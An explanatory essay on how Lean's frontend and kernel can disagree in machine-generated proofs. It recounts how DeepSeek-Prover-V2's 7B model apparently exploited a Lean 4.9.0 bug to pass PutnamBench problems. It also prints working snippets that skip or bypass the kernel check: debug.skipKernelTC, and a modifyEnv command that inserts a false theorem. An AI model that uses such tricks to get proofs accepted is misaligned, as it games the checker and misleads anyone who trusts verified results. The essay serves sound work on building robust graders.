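# Gaps between Lean's elaborator and kernel in machine-generated proofs

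## How Lean turns a proof script into a checked theorem

Lean is a programming language and proof assistant. Its users write definitions, theorems and proofs as text, and the software checks whether each proof establishes its theorem. Mathematicians have used Lean to build a large shared library, Mathlib, and developers of language models use Lean to grade the proofs their models write. Lean accepts a theorem in two stages. First, a large, programmable frontend turns the text into a formal object. Then a much smaller program, the kernel, checks that object against the rules of Lean's logic. The frontend is everything outside the kernel that reads source text, runs proof scripts and reports results to the user.

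Accounts of Lean's reliability usually rest on the second stage alone. MIT lecture notes from March 2026 call the kernel "the only component that must be trusted" and class everything else, including code from language models, as untrusted search. But a machine-generated file that Lean processes without errors or warnings may not prove the theorem it is supposed to prove. According to *Validating a Lean Proof*, a chapter of the official Lean Language Reference, this outcome means that the frontend has interpreted the statement using the notation and definitions in force in the file and its imports, and that the kernel has accepted a proof that follows from the definitions, theorems and axioms those files declare. Even this depends on the honesty of the people who wrote the imported libraries. If a language model wrote the file, it may also have written some of the notation and definitions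 that Lean used to interpret the statement.

The two accounts are compatible. According to *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a handbook on the kernel, trusting the kernel alone is enough only when someone has exported the proof for separate checking. Anyone who relies on Lean's own report also trusts the rest of Lean.

### From source text to proof term

A very small theorem is enough to see where that additional trust goes:

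```lean
theorem four : 2 + 2 = 4 := by decide
```

The statement is to the left of `:=` and the proof script, here a single instruction, is to the right. Lean's parser turns the line into a syntax tree, which records how the symbols are arranged but does not yet give `+` a meaning. The Lean Language Reference's *Elaboration and Compilation* explains that Lean parses, elaborates and checks each command before starting the next, and that any command may add new syntax. The parser therefore uses the grammar as the preceding commands have left it, and the meaning of a line can depend on every line above it.

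Lean next interprets notation, reading `2 + 2` as an application of a general addition function, `HAdd.hAdd`. The two forms sometimes behave differently, and nnarek (2025) asked why on the Lean community's chat. Alex Meiburg answered that `+` is almost just notation for the function, but that Lean infers missing arguments and inserts conversions between number types in a different order.

The elaborator, the part of the frontend that turns source text into fully explicit terms, then supplies what the author left out. The numeral 2 could denote a natural number, an integer or a real number; with nothing else to go on, Lean takes it to be a natural number. It must also find out what addition means for natural numbers, and for this it searches the registered instances. An instance is a definition that tells Lean what an overloaded symbol such as `+` means for a given type. The finished statement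 looks like this:

```lean
@Eq Nat
  (@HAdd.hAdd Nat Nat Nat (@instHAdd Nat instAddNat)
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2))
    (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 2 (instOfNatNat 2)))
  (@OfNat.ofNat Nat 4 (instOfNatNat 4))
```

Almost none of these names appear in the source line. For example, the elaborator inserted `instAddNat`, which fixes the meaning of `+`, after finding it by search.

The script still has to yield a proof. In Lean's logic a proposition is a type, and a proof of the proposition is a term of that type, so to check a proof is to check that a term has the type its theorem states. `decide` is a tactic, a program that constructs such a term. It looks for a procedure that computes whether the proposition is true, runs the procedure, and if the answer is `true` produces a term that appeals to the computation. According to the lecture notes *Introduction to Lean* (2026), the result for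 this theorem is

```lean
of_decide_eq_true (id (Eq.refl true))
```

This is the proof term, the explicit formal object that a proof script produces and the kernel checks. It is short because it leaves the arithmetic to the kernel. By contrast, the `simp` tactic rewrites expressions step by step and builds long, explicit chains of equalities.

### From the kernel to the compiled file

The kernel receives the statement and the proof term, but not the source line. The lemma `of_decide_eq_true` turns a proof of `decide (2 + 2 = 4) = true` into a proof of `2 + 2 = 4`. The term gives the lemma `Eq.refl true`, a proof that `true` equals `true`, wrapped in `id`, which returns its argument unchanged. This proof has the type the lemma requires only if `decide (2 + 2 = 4)` evaluates to `true`. The kernel therefore evaluates it, following `HAdd.hAdd` through `instHAdd` and `instAddNat` down to ordinary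 addition on natural numbers, and accepts the term. The tactic had already done the same evaluation in the frontend, but the kernel does not rely on that result.

The elaborator also type-checks terms, so its role can be hard to distinguish from the kernel's. Murrills (2023) raised this question to open the discussion *What is the kernel, really?*, and Henrik Böving replied that the elaborator's type checker is more sophisticated because it works on terms with parts still missing. The kernel accepts only complete terms. It stays small because it does not have to infer missing arguments or check whether recursive functions terminate. The termination check is unnecessary because the elaborator has already translated recursion into a few primitive forms.

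Once the kernel has accepted the term, Lean stores `four` as a declaration in the environment, its table of the declarations accepted so far. A declaration is a named definition, theorem, axiom or inductive type, together with its type and, if it has one, its body. Later proofs can use the theorem by name. When the kernel checks another proof term that contains `four`, it looks up the theorem's statement in the environment without rechecking the proof. Mathlib has 283,000 theorems, according to *Introduction to Lean*, and they depend on one another in long chains, so rechecking every earlier proof at each use would be impractical.

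Whether a checked theorem can be trusted therefore depends on how entries get into the table. Lean's API documentation describes them as constants "already type checked by the kernel", which is how the table should be filled. Lean assumes this is true of every entry and does not check again, as Limperg's *PSA about trusting Lean proofs* (2023) pointed out.

The assumption carries over from file to file, because the kernel does not recheck imported declarations. When Lean reaches the end of a file, it writes the new declarations to a compiled .olean file in the same layout they have in memory, so that another file can import them almost at once. The API documentation mentions a trust level above which the kernel assumes imported declarations are correct, but Mario Carneiro, who has since written a second kernel for Lean, reported in Limperg's thread that the setting did nothing in Lean 4.

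### User code in the kernel's process

A metaprogram is Lean code that runs while Lean is processing a file and can create or change declarations. Every tactic is a metaprogram, including `decide`. Lean's developers wrote the elaborator and the tactic system in Lean itself, so users can call the elaborator's functions and write tactics as freely as the core developers can (Carneiro, 2024, *Lean4Lean*). A new tactic is ready for use in the next command, without rebuilding the prover. In Murrills's thread, Carneiro had earlier called this configurability a deliverable of the language that an elaborator in C++ could hardly reproduce.

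This freedom also means that user code runs in the same process as the kernel. A metaprogram can read and write files and run other programs, and importing a file runs its initialisation code. In Lean 3, the previous version, the environment was an opaque C++ object that user code could access only through a fixed set of functions. In Lean 4 the environment is an ordinary Lean data structure, and Carneiro commented in Limperg's thread that nothing really prevents a user from constructing one with any contents.

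Arthur Adjedj argued in the thread that Lean should again let users add declarations only through the function that calls the kernel. Eric Wieser saw a case for the open design, which lets a program save an environment and reload it without rechecking everything. Joachim Breitner raised the more basic problem that code that can perform arbitrary input and output could in theory replace the kernel with a tampered one, so a narrower interface would not stop a determined attacker. Sebastian Ullrich likewise held that metaprograms in the same process are "inherently problematic for absolute soundness" and recommended checkers that run outside that process.

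Carneiro drew the most general conclusion, that a proof assistant should be regarded as a "proof compiler". It turns high-level text into low-level proofs and should produce good output, but a small separate checker, running in its own process, should certify that output. Petur Vetle objected in the thread that people who trust Lean should be able to trust a proof that Lean accepts, and Shreyas Srinivas added that an unsound proof, unlike a faulty program, never crashes, so nobody would notice. Carneiro answered that Lean checks proofs as a convenience to their authors, who gain nothing by fooling it. This seems right for people working on their own proofs, but it doesn't help someone who has to judge a stranger's file. For that reader, the proof-compiler view implies that a file with no frontend errors has not yet been certified.

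### Two gaps and a soundness bug

A reader who trusts Lean's report can be wrong either because the kernel never checked the declaration or because it checked a different proposition from the one the reader sees.

A metaprogram might bypass the kernel and write a theorem `five : 2 + 2 = 5` straight into the environment with an invalid proof term. `five` is then an unchecked declaration, meaning one that is in the environment although the kernel never accepted it. The kernel still checks any later theorem that cites `five`, and that theorem passes because the kernel takes `five` as given. *Elaboration and Compilation* allows for metaprograms that avoid the kernel check, and the API documentation lists a function that adds a declaration without checking it. When *Elaboration and Compilation* states that every path by which Lean adds to the environment includes a kernel check, it is best read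 as describing ordinary use.

In the other case, the kernel checks the proof correctly but the reader misunderstands what was proved. Wieser's example in the thread was an instance, hidden in a very long file, that defines the sum of any two natural numbers as 5. The elaborator uses this instance in place of `instAddNat`, so `2 + 2 = 5` becomes a true statement about the redefined operation, and the kernel correctly accepts the proof. The reader may not notice the change on screen. The Lean community's *Overview* of metaprogramming explains that the text Lean displays comes from the delaborator, a frontend component that turns terms back into readable notation and leaves out instances by default.

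Neither case is a soundness bug, which is a kernel fault that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Carneiro declined to use the term for Limperg's discovery because the logic is unaffected and the trick only avoids the check. Running the stored declarations through the kernel again will catch `five`, but a kernel with a soundness bug would accept the same bad proof twice, and a hidden instance would correctly pass both times. Carneiro counts no reported soundness bugs in the Lean 3 kernel over its whole release history, but some in the Lean 4 kernel, which its developers had extended to improve performance. *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug* (2026), a post by a formal-methods researcher and a Lean metaprogrammer, refers to a recent wave of them.

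### Honest and malicious proofs

How much a reader should guard against these problems depends on where the proof came from. *Validating a Lean Proof* distinguishes honest proof attempts from malicious ones. An attempt is honest if its goal is to create a valid proof. It and its tactics may contain mistakes, but it may not contain code whose only evident purpose is to circumvent the system, such as the option that switches off the kernel's check. Malicious code is written to mislead the user, exploit bugs or compromise the system. The chapter puts unreviewed AI-generated proofs and programs in the malicious category.

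The chapter does not argue the point at length, but its reason is apparent because it uses the distinction to decide how much protection a reader needs. Protection against benign mistakes is enough for an honest attempt, but not for a file that may contain a working exploit, even if the language model that wrote it had no intent to mislead anyone.

One way to train a model to write proofs is reinforcement learning, in which the model produces many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. For Lean proofs, the score is often just whether Lean accepts the proof. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) bases its reward mainly on whether the proof compiles, with a further reward for correct format. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (2026) combines a reward for the whole proof with rewards for single tactics, and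 subtracts the average whole-proof reward to account for the problem's difficulty.

Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a hard theorem under the whole-proof reward alone, which gives 1 to a file that compiles and 0 to one that does not. Seven are honest attempts that fail. The eighth compiles because it leaves an unchecked declaration in the environment. Subtracting the average reward of 1/8 leaves the eighth attempt with 7/8 and each of the others with −1/8, so training moves the model towards the exploit. The model only has to hit on the exploit once for this to happen, and it doesn't need to intend to deceive.

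Search can also favor exploits, even without training. *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving* (Vamshi and Yang, 2026) leaves the model unchanged and uses the share of its attempts that compile, along with a second model's score, to decide which lines of proof to pursue, so a line that leads to an exploit looks promising. In Limperg's thread in 2023, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician who was then planning a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, wondered what would happen when language models discovered such tricks and began to win olympiad medals with them. The first well-documented case was more modest. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B, a model trained to write Lean proofs, came to exploit a fault in Lean 4.9.0 that let incomplete proofs compile.

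## What a clean build and an axiom list show

Lean gives an author three ordinary signs that a proof is finished: a mark in the editor, a clean build, and a list of the axioms the theorem depends on. All three come from the frontend and take almost no effort to obtain.

### Check marks and builds

Visual Studio Code shows two blue check marks in the margin beside a theorem once Lean has elaborated its statement and the kernel has accepted its proof. According to the Lean Language Reference, the marks rule out missing steps, failed tactics and honest bugs in tactics, and they show that Lean has finished checking the proof. They also rule out an explicit `sorry` in the theorem's own proof. The keyword `sorry` stands in for an unwritten proof, and Lean accepts it for any proposition but issues a warning.

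The marks cover only the theorem they appear beside. If the proof of `four` cited a lemma whose own proof was `sorry`, the marks would still appear beside `four`. A reader who relies on them therefore trusts that the developers of every imported library were honest, looked for the same marks beside their own theorems, and used no unsound axiom.

The command `lake build`, which runs Lean's build tool on a project, gives the same assurance if it finishes without errors or warnings. A project with unfinished proofs can still build, because `sorry` causes only a warning. The option `--wfail` makes the build fail on any warning, but machine-generated proofs often trigger harmless warnings about unused variables or tactics that do nothing, so this option would reject many correct proofs. A less strict check looks only for the warning that mentions `sorry`. When Rute (2025), in *What are all the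 checks in Mathlib*, asked how the library guards against unfinished proofs, Yury Kudryashov answered that as of May 2025 Mathlib relied on that warning and on human review, and had no automatic check of axioms.

### The axiom list

An axiom is a declaration that Lean accepts without proof. The command `#print axioms four` lists every axiom that `four` uses, directly or indirectly. Three axioms belong to Lean's standard logic. `propext` makes logically equivalent propositions equal, `Quot.sound` makes related elements equal in a quotient, and `Classical.choice` picks an element from any type known to have one. The Reference describes these three as benign, and any other name in the list needs an explanation.

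`sorryAx` is the axiom that Lean puts in place of a missing proof, so its name in the list means that the theorem or one of its dependencies is incomplete. `Lean.trustCompiler` means that some step relies on the result of compiled Lean code, which the kernel accepts without repeating the calculation. Any further name belongs to an axiom declared in the file or one of its imports, and the proof can be trusted only if that axiom can.

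The axiom list follows dependencies, so it reveals the unfinished lemma that the check marks don't show. The reader still has to trust the library authors, because a metaprogram can leave an unchecked declaration in the environment without changing the list. The list is also useful only if the theorem exists, which nobody had much reason to doubt until the spring of 2025.

### The DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proofs

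In *DeepSeek-Prover-V2* (late April 2025), Ren, Shao and colleagues presented two DeepSeek language models that write Lean proofs, with 671 billion and 7 billion parameters. They tested both on PutnamBench, a set of problems from the Putnam undergraduate competition written as Lean statements. The larger model solved 49 of the 658 problems with up to 1,024 attempts at each. The best earlier system in their comparison had solved 8, on a slightly smaller version of the benchmark.

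The smaller model then solved 13 problems that the larger one had missed, which brought the total to 62. Ren and colleagues presented this as a skill the model had discovered through reinforcement learning. Its proofs often used `Cardinal.toNat`, a function that turns the size of a set into a natural number, and they took this to be a technique for problems about finite sets. They printed two of these proofs in an appendix.

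A day later, readers of Jiang's (2025) thread *DeepSeek-Prover V2* on the Lean community's chat noticed that both printed proofs used `apply?`. This tactic searches the library for lemmas that might fit the current goal and prints them as suggestions. If none of them finishes the goal, the tactic closes it with a hidden `sorry`. Eric Wieser explained that this spares users an error about a goal they are still working on. Wang Jingting saw that apart from `apply?` the two proofs established nothing of substance, and Rute pointed out that most of the theorem's assumptions went unused.

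Pietro Monticone found a third case among DeepSeek's published solutions to miniF2F, a benchmark of school-level and olympiad problems. The model used `apply?` in place of a proof of the inequality between arithmetic and geometric means. The search could not have succeeded, because the model's version of the inequality is false. Its exponent `1 / m` is a division of natural numbers, which Lean rounds down to 0 whenever `m` is greater than 1.

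Yet DeepSeek's checker had accepted all three. Huajian Xin, a co-author who had since left the project, said that the checker for the previous model relied on Lean's warning messages and that the new one should work the same way. Participants trying to explain the missing `sorry` warning first suspected the REPL, a program that passes code to Lean and returns its messages, and later a cap on the number of messages, like the editor's limit of 500. Thomas Zhu ruled both out by compiling DeepSeek's miniF2F solutions directly in a clean Lean 4.9.0 project. The warning was still missing, so the fault lay in Lean.

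### How Lean lost the error message

Zhu (2025), in *apply? might suppress other warnings/errors*, reduced the three faulty proofs to a theorem of three lines that depended on a single Mathlib file. Kim Morrison, who works on Lean, removed that dependency too and added a line that tries to use the result:

```lean
theorem f : False := by
  have := Type _
  apply?

example : False := f   -- error: unknown identifier 'f'
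```

Lean 4.9.0 processes the theorem without an error or a warning, although `False` has no proof. It then rejects the last line because no theorem named `f` exists.

The second line's role is less obvious. To avoid paradoxes, Lean sorts types into a hierarchy of levels called universes. `Type _` stands for the types at a level the author has left open, and the statement `False` mentions no such level. Lean does not allow a proof to introduce a universe level that neither the statement nor the author has declared, so it should report an error here. `Cardinal.toNat` had the same effect in the PutnamBench proofs, because cardinals exist at every level and nothing in the proof determined which level the model meant.

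Zhu worked out what happens next from Lean's source code. `apply?` finds no proof of `False` and fills the gap with a synthetic `sorry`. Lean reserves this kind of `sorry` for places where it has already reported an error, and it suppresses later messages that contain one so that a single mistake does not produce a series of error messages. `apply?` broke this convention by creating a synthetic `sorry` without reporting anything.

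Lean then checks for undeclared universe levels, finds one and raises the error. But the error message includes the faulty expression, which contains the synthetic `sorry`, so Lean discards the message as a repeat. The error still stops work on the theorem, so Lean never sends it to the kernel or adds it to the environment. Lean would have warned that the theorem used `sorry` when adding it, and DeepSeek's checker looks for that warning.

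Both conditions are necessary. Monticone confirmed that `apply?` on a bare `False` does produce the `sorry` warning in Lean 4.9.0. If an ordinary `sorry` replaces the synthetic one, the universe error reappears.

Lean's developers had removed this path before anyone reported it. Zhu traced the repair to change 5402, released in version 4.13.0. The change moved the universe check later and let Lean continue after a failure, so Lean stores `f` and prints the warning. DeepSeek was still using version 4.9.0, from the previous summer, because it reused its earlier model's testing environment. The repair left the underlying behavior of `apply?` in place, though. Zhu found that putting `apply?` inside the type of a recursive definition still silenced every message in the current release. On 5 May 2025, Morrison announced a fix for that variant, change 8231, to appear in version 4.20.0-rc3.

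Rute had at first called the fault a soundness bug, but Patrick Massot objected that the term has a precise meaning, which concerns the kernel. Morrison classed the fault as a user-interface bug because Lean dropped an error message and nobody could use the supposed proof of `False` to prove anything else. That is correct, but a grader that reads only the messages could still accept the supposed proof.

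### Which results were wrong

The two printed proofs, which came from the 7B model, relied on a hidden `sorry`, but the 49 from the 671B model did not. The news spread without this distinction. InfoQ (2025) quoted Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research institute Epoch AI, who wrote that discussion among Lean users suggested "the PutnamBench proofs are nonsense" and relied on a hidden `sorry`.

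George Tsoukalas, who maintains the PutnamBench leaderboard, checked those 49 proofs with SafeVerify, which compares a compiled proof with a trusted statement. He reported on 3 June that all of them passed. When he read them against the original problems, he found that two of the formal statements contained slips that made the problems much easier than intended. After he sent DeepSeek the corrected statements, the count was 47 of 657. The difference comes from errors in the benchmark, not from `apply?`. Later work uses the corrected figure. *Goedel-Prover-V2*, for example, compares its model with a record of 47.

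The bug affects the third figure, 62, through the 13 additional problems credited to the 7B model. Two of that model's proofs, the ones in the appendix, are known to be bad. Zhu strongly suspected that every proof in which the model used `Cardinal.toNat` had the same fault. DeepSeek revised the paper in the summer of 2025. According to GasStationManager, a participant in the discussions who built SafeVerify, the new version acknowledges that the 7B model used the bug to pass several PutnamBench problems. Nobody in these discussions gave an exact number of affected problems.

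The original results gave some reason to doubt the 13 proofs. The 7B model can either write a proof at once (the quick mode) or reason in words first, and the 13 came from the quick mode. In that mode it solved 23 PutnamBench problems, while the 671B model solved 16 in the same mode and the 7B model solved 11 when it reasoned first. On ProofNet, a set of textbook problems, reasoning helped as usual, raising the 7B model from 24.7% to 29.6%. If all 13 proofs were false, the quick mode would be left with 10 PutnamBench problems, close to the 11 solved with reasoning. This doesn't prove that all 13 were false, but someone should have read the proofs when a small model outperformed a large one in only one mode and on only one benchmark.

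Only one miniF2F proof was faulty, and it belongs to the validation set, so the headline score of 88.9% on the test set is unaffected. In the revised paper, the corresponding row fell from 18 of 18 to 17 of 18, and DeepSeek removed the file from its published solutions. GasStationManager ran the published solutions through SafeVerify, and every other proof passed, including one that needed a machine with more memory.

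GasStationManager also inferred that the 671B model wrote the bad miniF2F proof, because the row appears in a table of that model's results. This would conflict with the revised paper, which describes the behaviour as absent from the larger model's output. But an earlier model may have produced the proof, because Ren and colleagues collected the validation results throughout training and used the finished 671B model only for problems that were still unsolved.

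### Whether the model exploited the bug

Rute first said the miniF2F proof was probably an example of an AI agent finding and exploiting a bug in Lean, but apologised later that day for being too sensationalist. Zhu first thought the combination was a coincidence, but changed his mind after seeing that the 7B model had introduced `Cardinal.toNat` "completely out of the blue". GasStationManager expected any model trained with reinforcement learning to exploit such bugs, because training rewards the resulting proofs as correct.

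The disagreement is about whether training made proofs that rely on the bug more frequent because the checker accepted them. If it did, the model exploited the bug. If the model wrote such proofs only as often as it already tended to, and the faulty checker let some through, it merely hit the bug. Neither account requires the model to have understood universe levels.

The best evidence for exploitation comes from Xin, who had not seen `apply?` in any proof by the previous model, whose checker relied on the same warnings. Training could also have spread the use of `apply?`, because Ren and colleagues fed accepted proofs back into the training data and used data from this process to train the 7B model's quick mode.

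However, Rute was surprised that the model did not use `apply?` far more often, since the trick works on any goal. The model's scores would have been much higher if it had. In quick mode, the 7B model solved 11 problems with 32 attempts each, 15 with 128 and 23 with 1,024. If it had used the trick successfully in one attempt in a thousand on every kind of problem, the chance of at least one success in 1,024 attempts would have been 1 − 0.999^1024, or about 64%, and it would have "solved" about 415 of the 649 problems that run on Lean 4.9.0. It must have used the trick much less often than that, or only on a few kinds of problem, such as those that already involve the size of a set. Leni Aniva suggested that DeepSeek had not trained the model long enough for the trick to become dominant.

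The frequent use of `Cardinal.toNat` in accepted proofs is weak evidence that the model learned to exploit the bug. On a problem the model cannot solve, the only attempts that pass are those that trigger the bug, however rare they are among all attempts. A better test would count every attempt, including failures, throughout training. If the model learned to exploit the bug, `apply?` and an undeclared universe level should appear together more and more often after the checker first rewards the combination, then less often if training continues with a checker that rejects it. If the model only hit the bug by chance, the rate should stay flat in both cases. This test would require DeepSeek's training records. The public evidence fits a weak learned habit somewhat better than pure chance, mainly because of Xin's observation and the odd results of the quick mode.

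### Looking for the theorem

For someone who has to accept or reject a file, the model's history matters less than which checks would have stopped the proof. On Lean 4.9.0 the minimised example and the PutnamBench proof that Zhu reproduced behave as follows:

| Check | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Messages in the editor | No errors or warnings | Lean discarded the universe error and stopped before the `sorry` warning |
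| `lake build --wfail` | Success | The build relies on the same messages |
| lean4checker | Success | The compiled file contains no such theorem |
| `#print axioms` | "unknown constant" | The theorem is not in the environment |
| Citing the theorem in another proof | "unknown identifier" | The theorem is not in the environment |

Several participants were surprised that the file passed lean4checker, which Lean users regard as a much stronger test than a build. The tool runs the declarations in a compiled file through the kernel again, but here Lean had stored no declarations for it to check. *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List* (Rute, 2025), a set of recommendations to DeepSeek, reports that `#print axioms` does catch the fault, though not in the way its designers intended. The command cannot find the theorem, so it never lists `sorryAx`.

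A grader should therefore first check that the environment contains a theorem with the expected name. A script that runs `#print axioms` and rejects a proof only when the output contains `sorryAx` would have accepted all three DeepSeek proofs, since "unknown constant" does not contain that word. Rute's definition of a pass avoids this mistake by requiring the command to print a result for the theorem and allowing only the three standard axioms in that result.

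The test is still needed with an updated version of Lean. Morrison pointed out that a macro of a couple of lines can redefine the `theorem` command so that it does nothing. Any version of Lean will then accept a file that claims to prove `False`, without adding a theorem. Morrison thought that anyone who runs an AI pipeline or grades students' work should be responsible for checking that the theorem is there. Rute replied that Lean needs to provide a robust, easy-to-use grader, because otherwise people will be lazy and go without one.

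Rob Lewis had already written an autograder for teaching that looks up each required theorem by name in a student's file. Morrison and Lewis tried it on the minimised example. On Lean 4.9.0, it reported "Declaration not found in submission". On version 4.15.0, where Lean does store the theorem, it reported that the proof contained `sorry`.

Mathlib had no such test. Kudryashov told Rute that if Lean silently failed on a theorem, nobody would notice until someone tried to use it. Kevin Buzzard added that the `apply?` trick would still not have reached the library, because Mathlib's automated checks reject any tactic that leaves suggestions in the output. That protection is incidental, and a smaller project without the rule would not have it.

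The axiom list can also fail in the opposite direction. While investigating the miniF2F proof, Zhu found a separate bug in Lean 4.19.0. If a proof contained an undeclared universe level and an ordinary `sorry`, Lean reported an error, but `#print axioms` then reported that the theorem depended on no axioms. That version can process proofs in parallel, and the theorem had entered the frontend's table but not the kernel's. The command checked both tables and skipped the theorem when it was missing from the second. Massot considered `#print axioms` a convenience command and thought it would be nice to make it more reliable. Zhu replied that people expect it to be correct, since well-known announcements of formal proofs have relied on it.

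A build would have exposed the 4.19.0 bug, because Lean reported an error, and the axiom command would have exposed the 4.9.0 bug, so Zhu recommended running both. Citing the theorem in another proof exposes the problem in either case, because the kernel has to look the theorem up in its own table. On 4.19.0, a theorem that cited the missing one failed with a kernel error. A successful citation shows that the kernel has an entry under that name, but the entry may still be an unchecked declaration.

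## Theorems stored without a kernel check

An unchecked declaration enters the environment when someone switches off the kernel's check or a metaprogram bypasses it. A single line that sets the option `debug.skipKernelTC` switches the check off. A metaprogram can bypass the check by writing an entry directly into Lean's table of declarations, or by turning off checking when it calls Lean's function for adding declarations.

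### Switching off the check

Lean normally adds a theorem to the environment through a function that has the kernel check it first. Lean's API documentation describes this function as "respecting debug.skipKernelTC", an option whose name abbreviates "type checking" as TC. If the option is `true`, the function stores the theorem without the check. The frontend works as usual, so a proof with a failing tactic still fails. The option lets through only errors that the frontend misses but the kernel would have caught.

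Lean has had the option since 2024. When a proof is slow, users can't easily tell whether the tactics or the kernel is taking the time, and running the proof again without the kernel's check shows which.

*Lean 4.22.0 performance regression with kernel type checking* (RexWang, September 2025) gives a two-line proof that adding 1 to the set of squares of the numbers from 1 to 1,000 leaves the set unchanged. This is true because 1 is already a square. The proof finished in seconds before Lean 4.22, but from that version on it took about 84 seconds. When the option to skip the kernel's check was set, it finished at once, so that check accounted for nearly all of the 84 seconds. RexWang also passed on Thomas Zhu's warning that the option can produce false positives and that people should avoid it in practice.

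Users have also turned to the option in worse cases, where every tactic succeeded but Lean then hung in the kernel. Lean's API documentation describes a lower-level function, which stores declarations without checking them, as a temporary workaround for kernel performance problems. It warns that the function compromises soundness, because a buggy tactic may produce an invalid proof that the kernel will not catch.

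The Lean Language Reference treats use of the option as a sign of an attempt to circumvent the system. RexWang's post shows that this is an unreliable guide to motive, since RexWang had a true theorem, a correct proof and a good reason to try the option. The rule is still right for finished work, because an author who has found out where the time goes no longer needs the option. A judge who finds it in a submitted file can delete the line and build again, which takes a minute and a half for RexWang's theorem.

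A time limit makes the option more attractive. A grader that allowed 60 seconds per proof would reject RexWang's file on Lean 4.22 but accept it with the option set. A model trained against that grader could learn to set the option for correct proofs that were merely slow, then also use it on proofs that the kernel would have rejected.

### A false theorem from an ordinary tactic

The API documentation's warning about buggy tactics describes something that happens. Rute (2025), in *Using `native_decide` to prove False?*, asked for ways to derive a contradiction with `native_decide`, a tactic that runs compiled code and trusts the result. Robin Arnez answered that anything which proves `False` without the tactic will do, and gave this example, shown here with comments:

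```lean
set_option debug.skipKernelTC true in  -- affects the next theorem only
theorem hiThere [Add Nat] : 1 + 1 = 2 := by
  simp                                 -- Lean stores this unchecked

theorem myFalse : False := by          -- the kernel does check this one
  have := @hiThere ⟨fun _ _ => 0⟩      -- supplies an addition
  simp only [instHAdd] at this         -- exposes that addition
  contradiction
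```

The word `in` at the end of the first line limits the option to one theorem. Without it, the option would stay on for everything after it.

The mistake in `hiThere` is the assumption `[Add Nat]`, which means "let some addition on the natural numbers be given". This need not be the usual addition. Such an assumption takes precedence over the registered instances, so Lean uses it to interpret the `+` in the statement. The theorem therefore claims that 1 + 1 = 2 holds for every binary operation on the natural numbers, including multiplication, which gives 1.

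Yet `simp` reports success. Its built-in procedure for adding numerals evidently matches the addition symbol and the two numerals and computes 2, without checking which addition the symbol stands for. This shortcut is normally harmless because the kernel evaluates the expression again, as it did for `four`. In `hiThere`, the kernel would reach a variable with no definition, fail to reduce 1 + 1 to 2, and reject the proof. The option skips this check, so Lean adds the false statement to the environment.

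`myFalse` then applies the statement to an operation for which it is false. Lean usually fills in a bracketed argument itself, but `@` lets the author supply one, in this case the function that returns 0 for any two numbers. The hypothesis `this` is now the claim that 1 + 1 = 2 when `+` means that function. The next line unfolds `instHAdd`, the wrapper that connects the `+` symbol to the supplied function. The left side evaluates to 0, so the hypothesis amounts to 0 = 2, and `contradiction` closes the goal.

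The kernel checks `myFalse` in full and correctly accepts it, because `False` follows from the statement of `hiThere`. A reader who inspects only the final theorem will find a proof that passes the kernel check, with no option attached. The axiom list doesn't reveal the problem either, because the option adds no axiom to the unchecked proof.

The fault in `simp`, one of the most common tactics in Lean, was unintentional. The Lean (2026) release notes for version 4.33.0 describe a similar fault in `grind`, a more powerful automatic tactic. `grind` could treat two ways of writing the same bit-vector constant as different values, and in one case it produced a proof that the kernel rejected. An author who leaves the option on may therefore store a false theorem without knowing it.

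### Writing a theorem into the table

A metaprogram doesn't need a faulty tactic, because it can supply the whole entry itself. Jannis Limperg had shown an example to Floris van Doorn, an experienced Lean user, and van Doorn's surprise prompted him to post it in September 2023. With small changes of layout and added comments, it looks like this:

```lean
import Lean
open Lean

elab "add_false" : command => do     -- defines a new command
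  modifyEnv fun env =>               -- that replaces the environment
    let constants := env.constants.insert `falso <|
      ConstantInfo.thmInfo {         -- an entry marked as a theorem
        name := `falso
        levelParams := []
        type := .const ``False []    -- its statement
        value := .const ``False [] } -- its supposed proof
    { env with constants }

add_false                            -- runs the command
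example : False := falso             -- Lean accepts this
```

`elab` defines a command called `add_false` and the code that Lean runs for it. That code calls `modifyEnv` to replace the current environment with a copy that has an extra entry in its table, named `falso`.

The entry has the same parts as any stored theorem. `levelParams`, the list of universe levels that the theorem mentions, is empty. `type` holds the statement, which is `False`. `value` should hold a proof term, but it holds `False` again. The kernel would reject this entry because a proof of `False` must have the type `False`, whereas `False` itself has the type `Prop`, the type of all propositions. However, the code never sends the entry to the kernel, so when the kernel checks the last line, it finds a theorem called `falso` with the required statement.

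Kevin Buzzard then derived a theorem `foo : False` from `falso` and asked for its axioms. Lean printed that `foo` "does not depend on any axioms". This is accurate, because `foo` depends on `falso`, which the metaprogram has marked as a theorem, and `falso` depends only on `False`, an ordinary definition in Lean's library. Buzzard asked how he could respond if, once he had finished his proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, someone accused him of cheating in this way.

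Shreyas Srinivas wondered whether a command could search the environment for proofs of `False`. Buzzard pointed out that an author could insert some other false statement, and Eric Wieser added that the statement need not be false. It could be a result that the author can't be bothered to prove. Wieser's case is the most plausible one in a machine-generated file. A model could reduce a hard theorem to one missing lemma and store that lemma unproved. The lemma might well be true, and in that case no search for contradictions would find it and a mathematician who read the statement would have no reason to object.

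False theorems can also make Lean programs unsafe, because programs can rely on theorems to show that an operation is safe. Petur Vetle used `falso` to prove that every number is a valid index into every array. Lean then compiled a function that relies on this theorem to read any position, and he called it with position 4 of a three-element array. Mario Carneiro replied that `sorry` and code marked `unsafe` can already cause such problems when Lean evaluates a program. Unlike `falso`, however, `sorry` shows up in the axiom list.

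Limperg did not expect much harm. The most realistic misuse he could think of was academic fraud, in which a researcher hides the trick inside an impressive automatic tactic and publishes the proofs it finds. Others who tried the tactic might discover that it also proves false statements. This safeguard depends on reuse, so it would not catch a tactic that a model writes for one submission and nobody applies to another problem.

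### Removed, replaced and circular declarations

The fault in `falso` is easy to detect because its body doesn't have the type its statement requires. Wieser wrote a short command that compares the two and showed that it rejects `falso`, though he warned that it was almost certainly not robust. Other participants soon described edits that such a comparison would miss.

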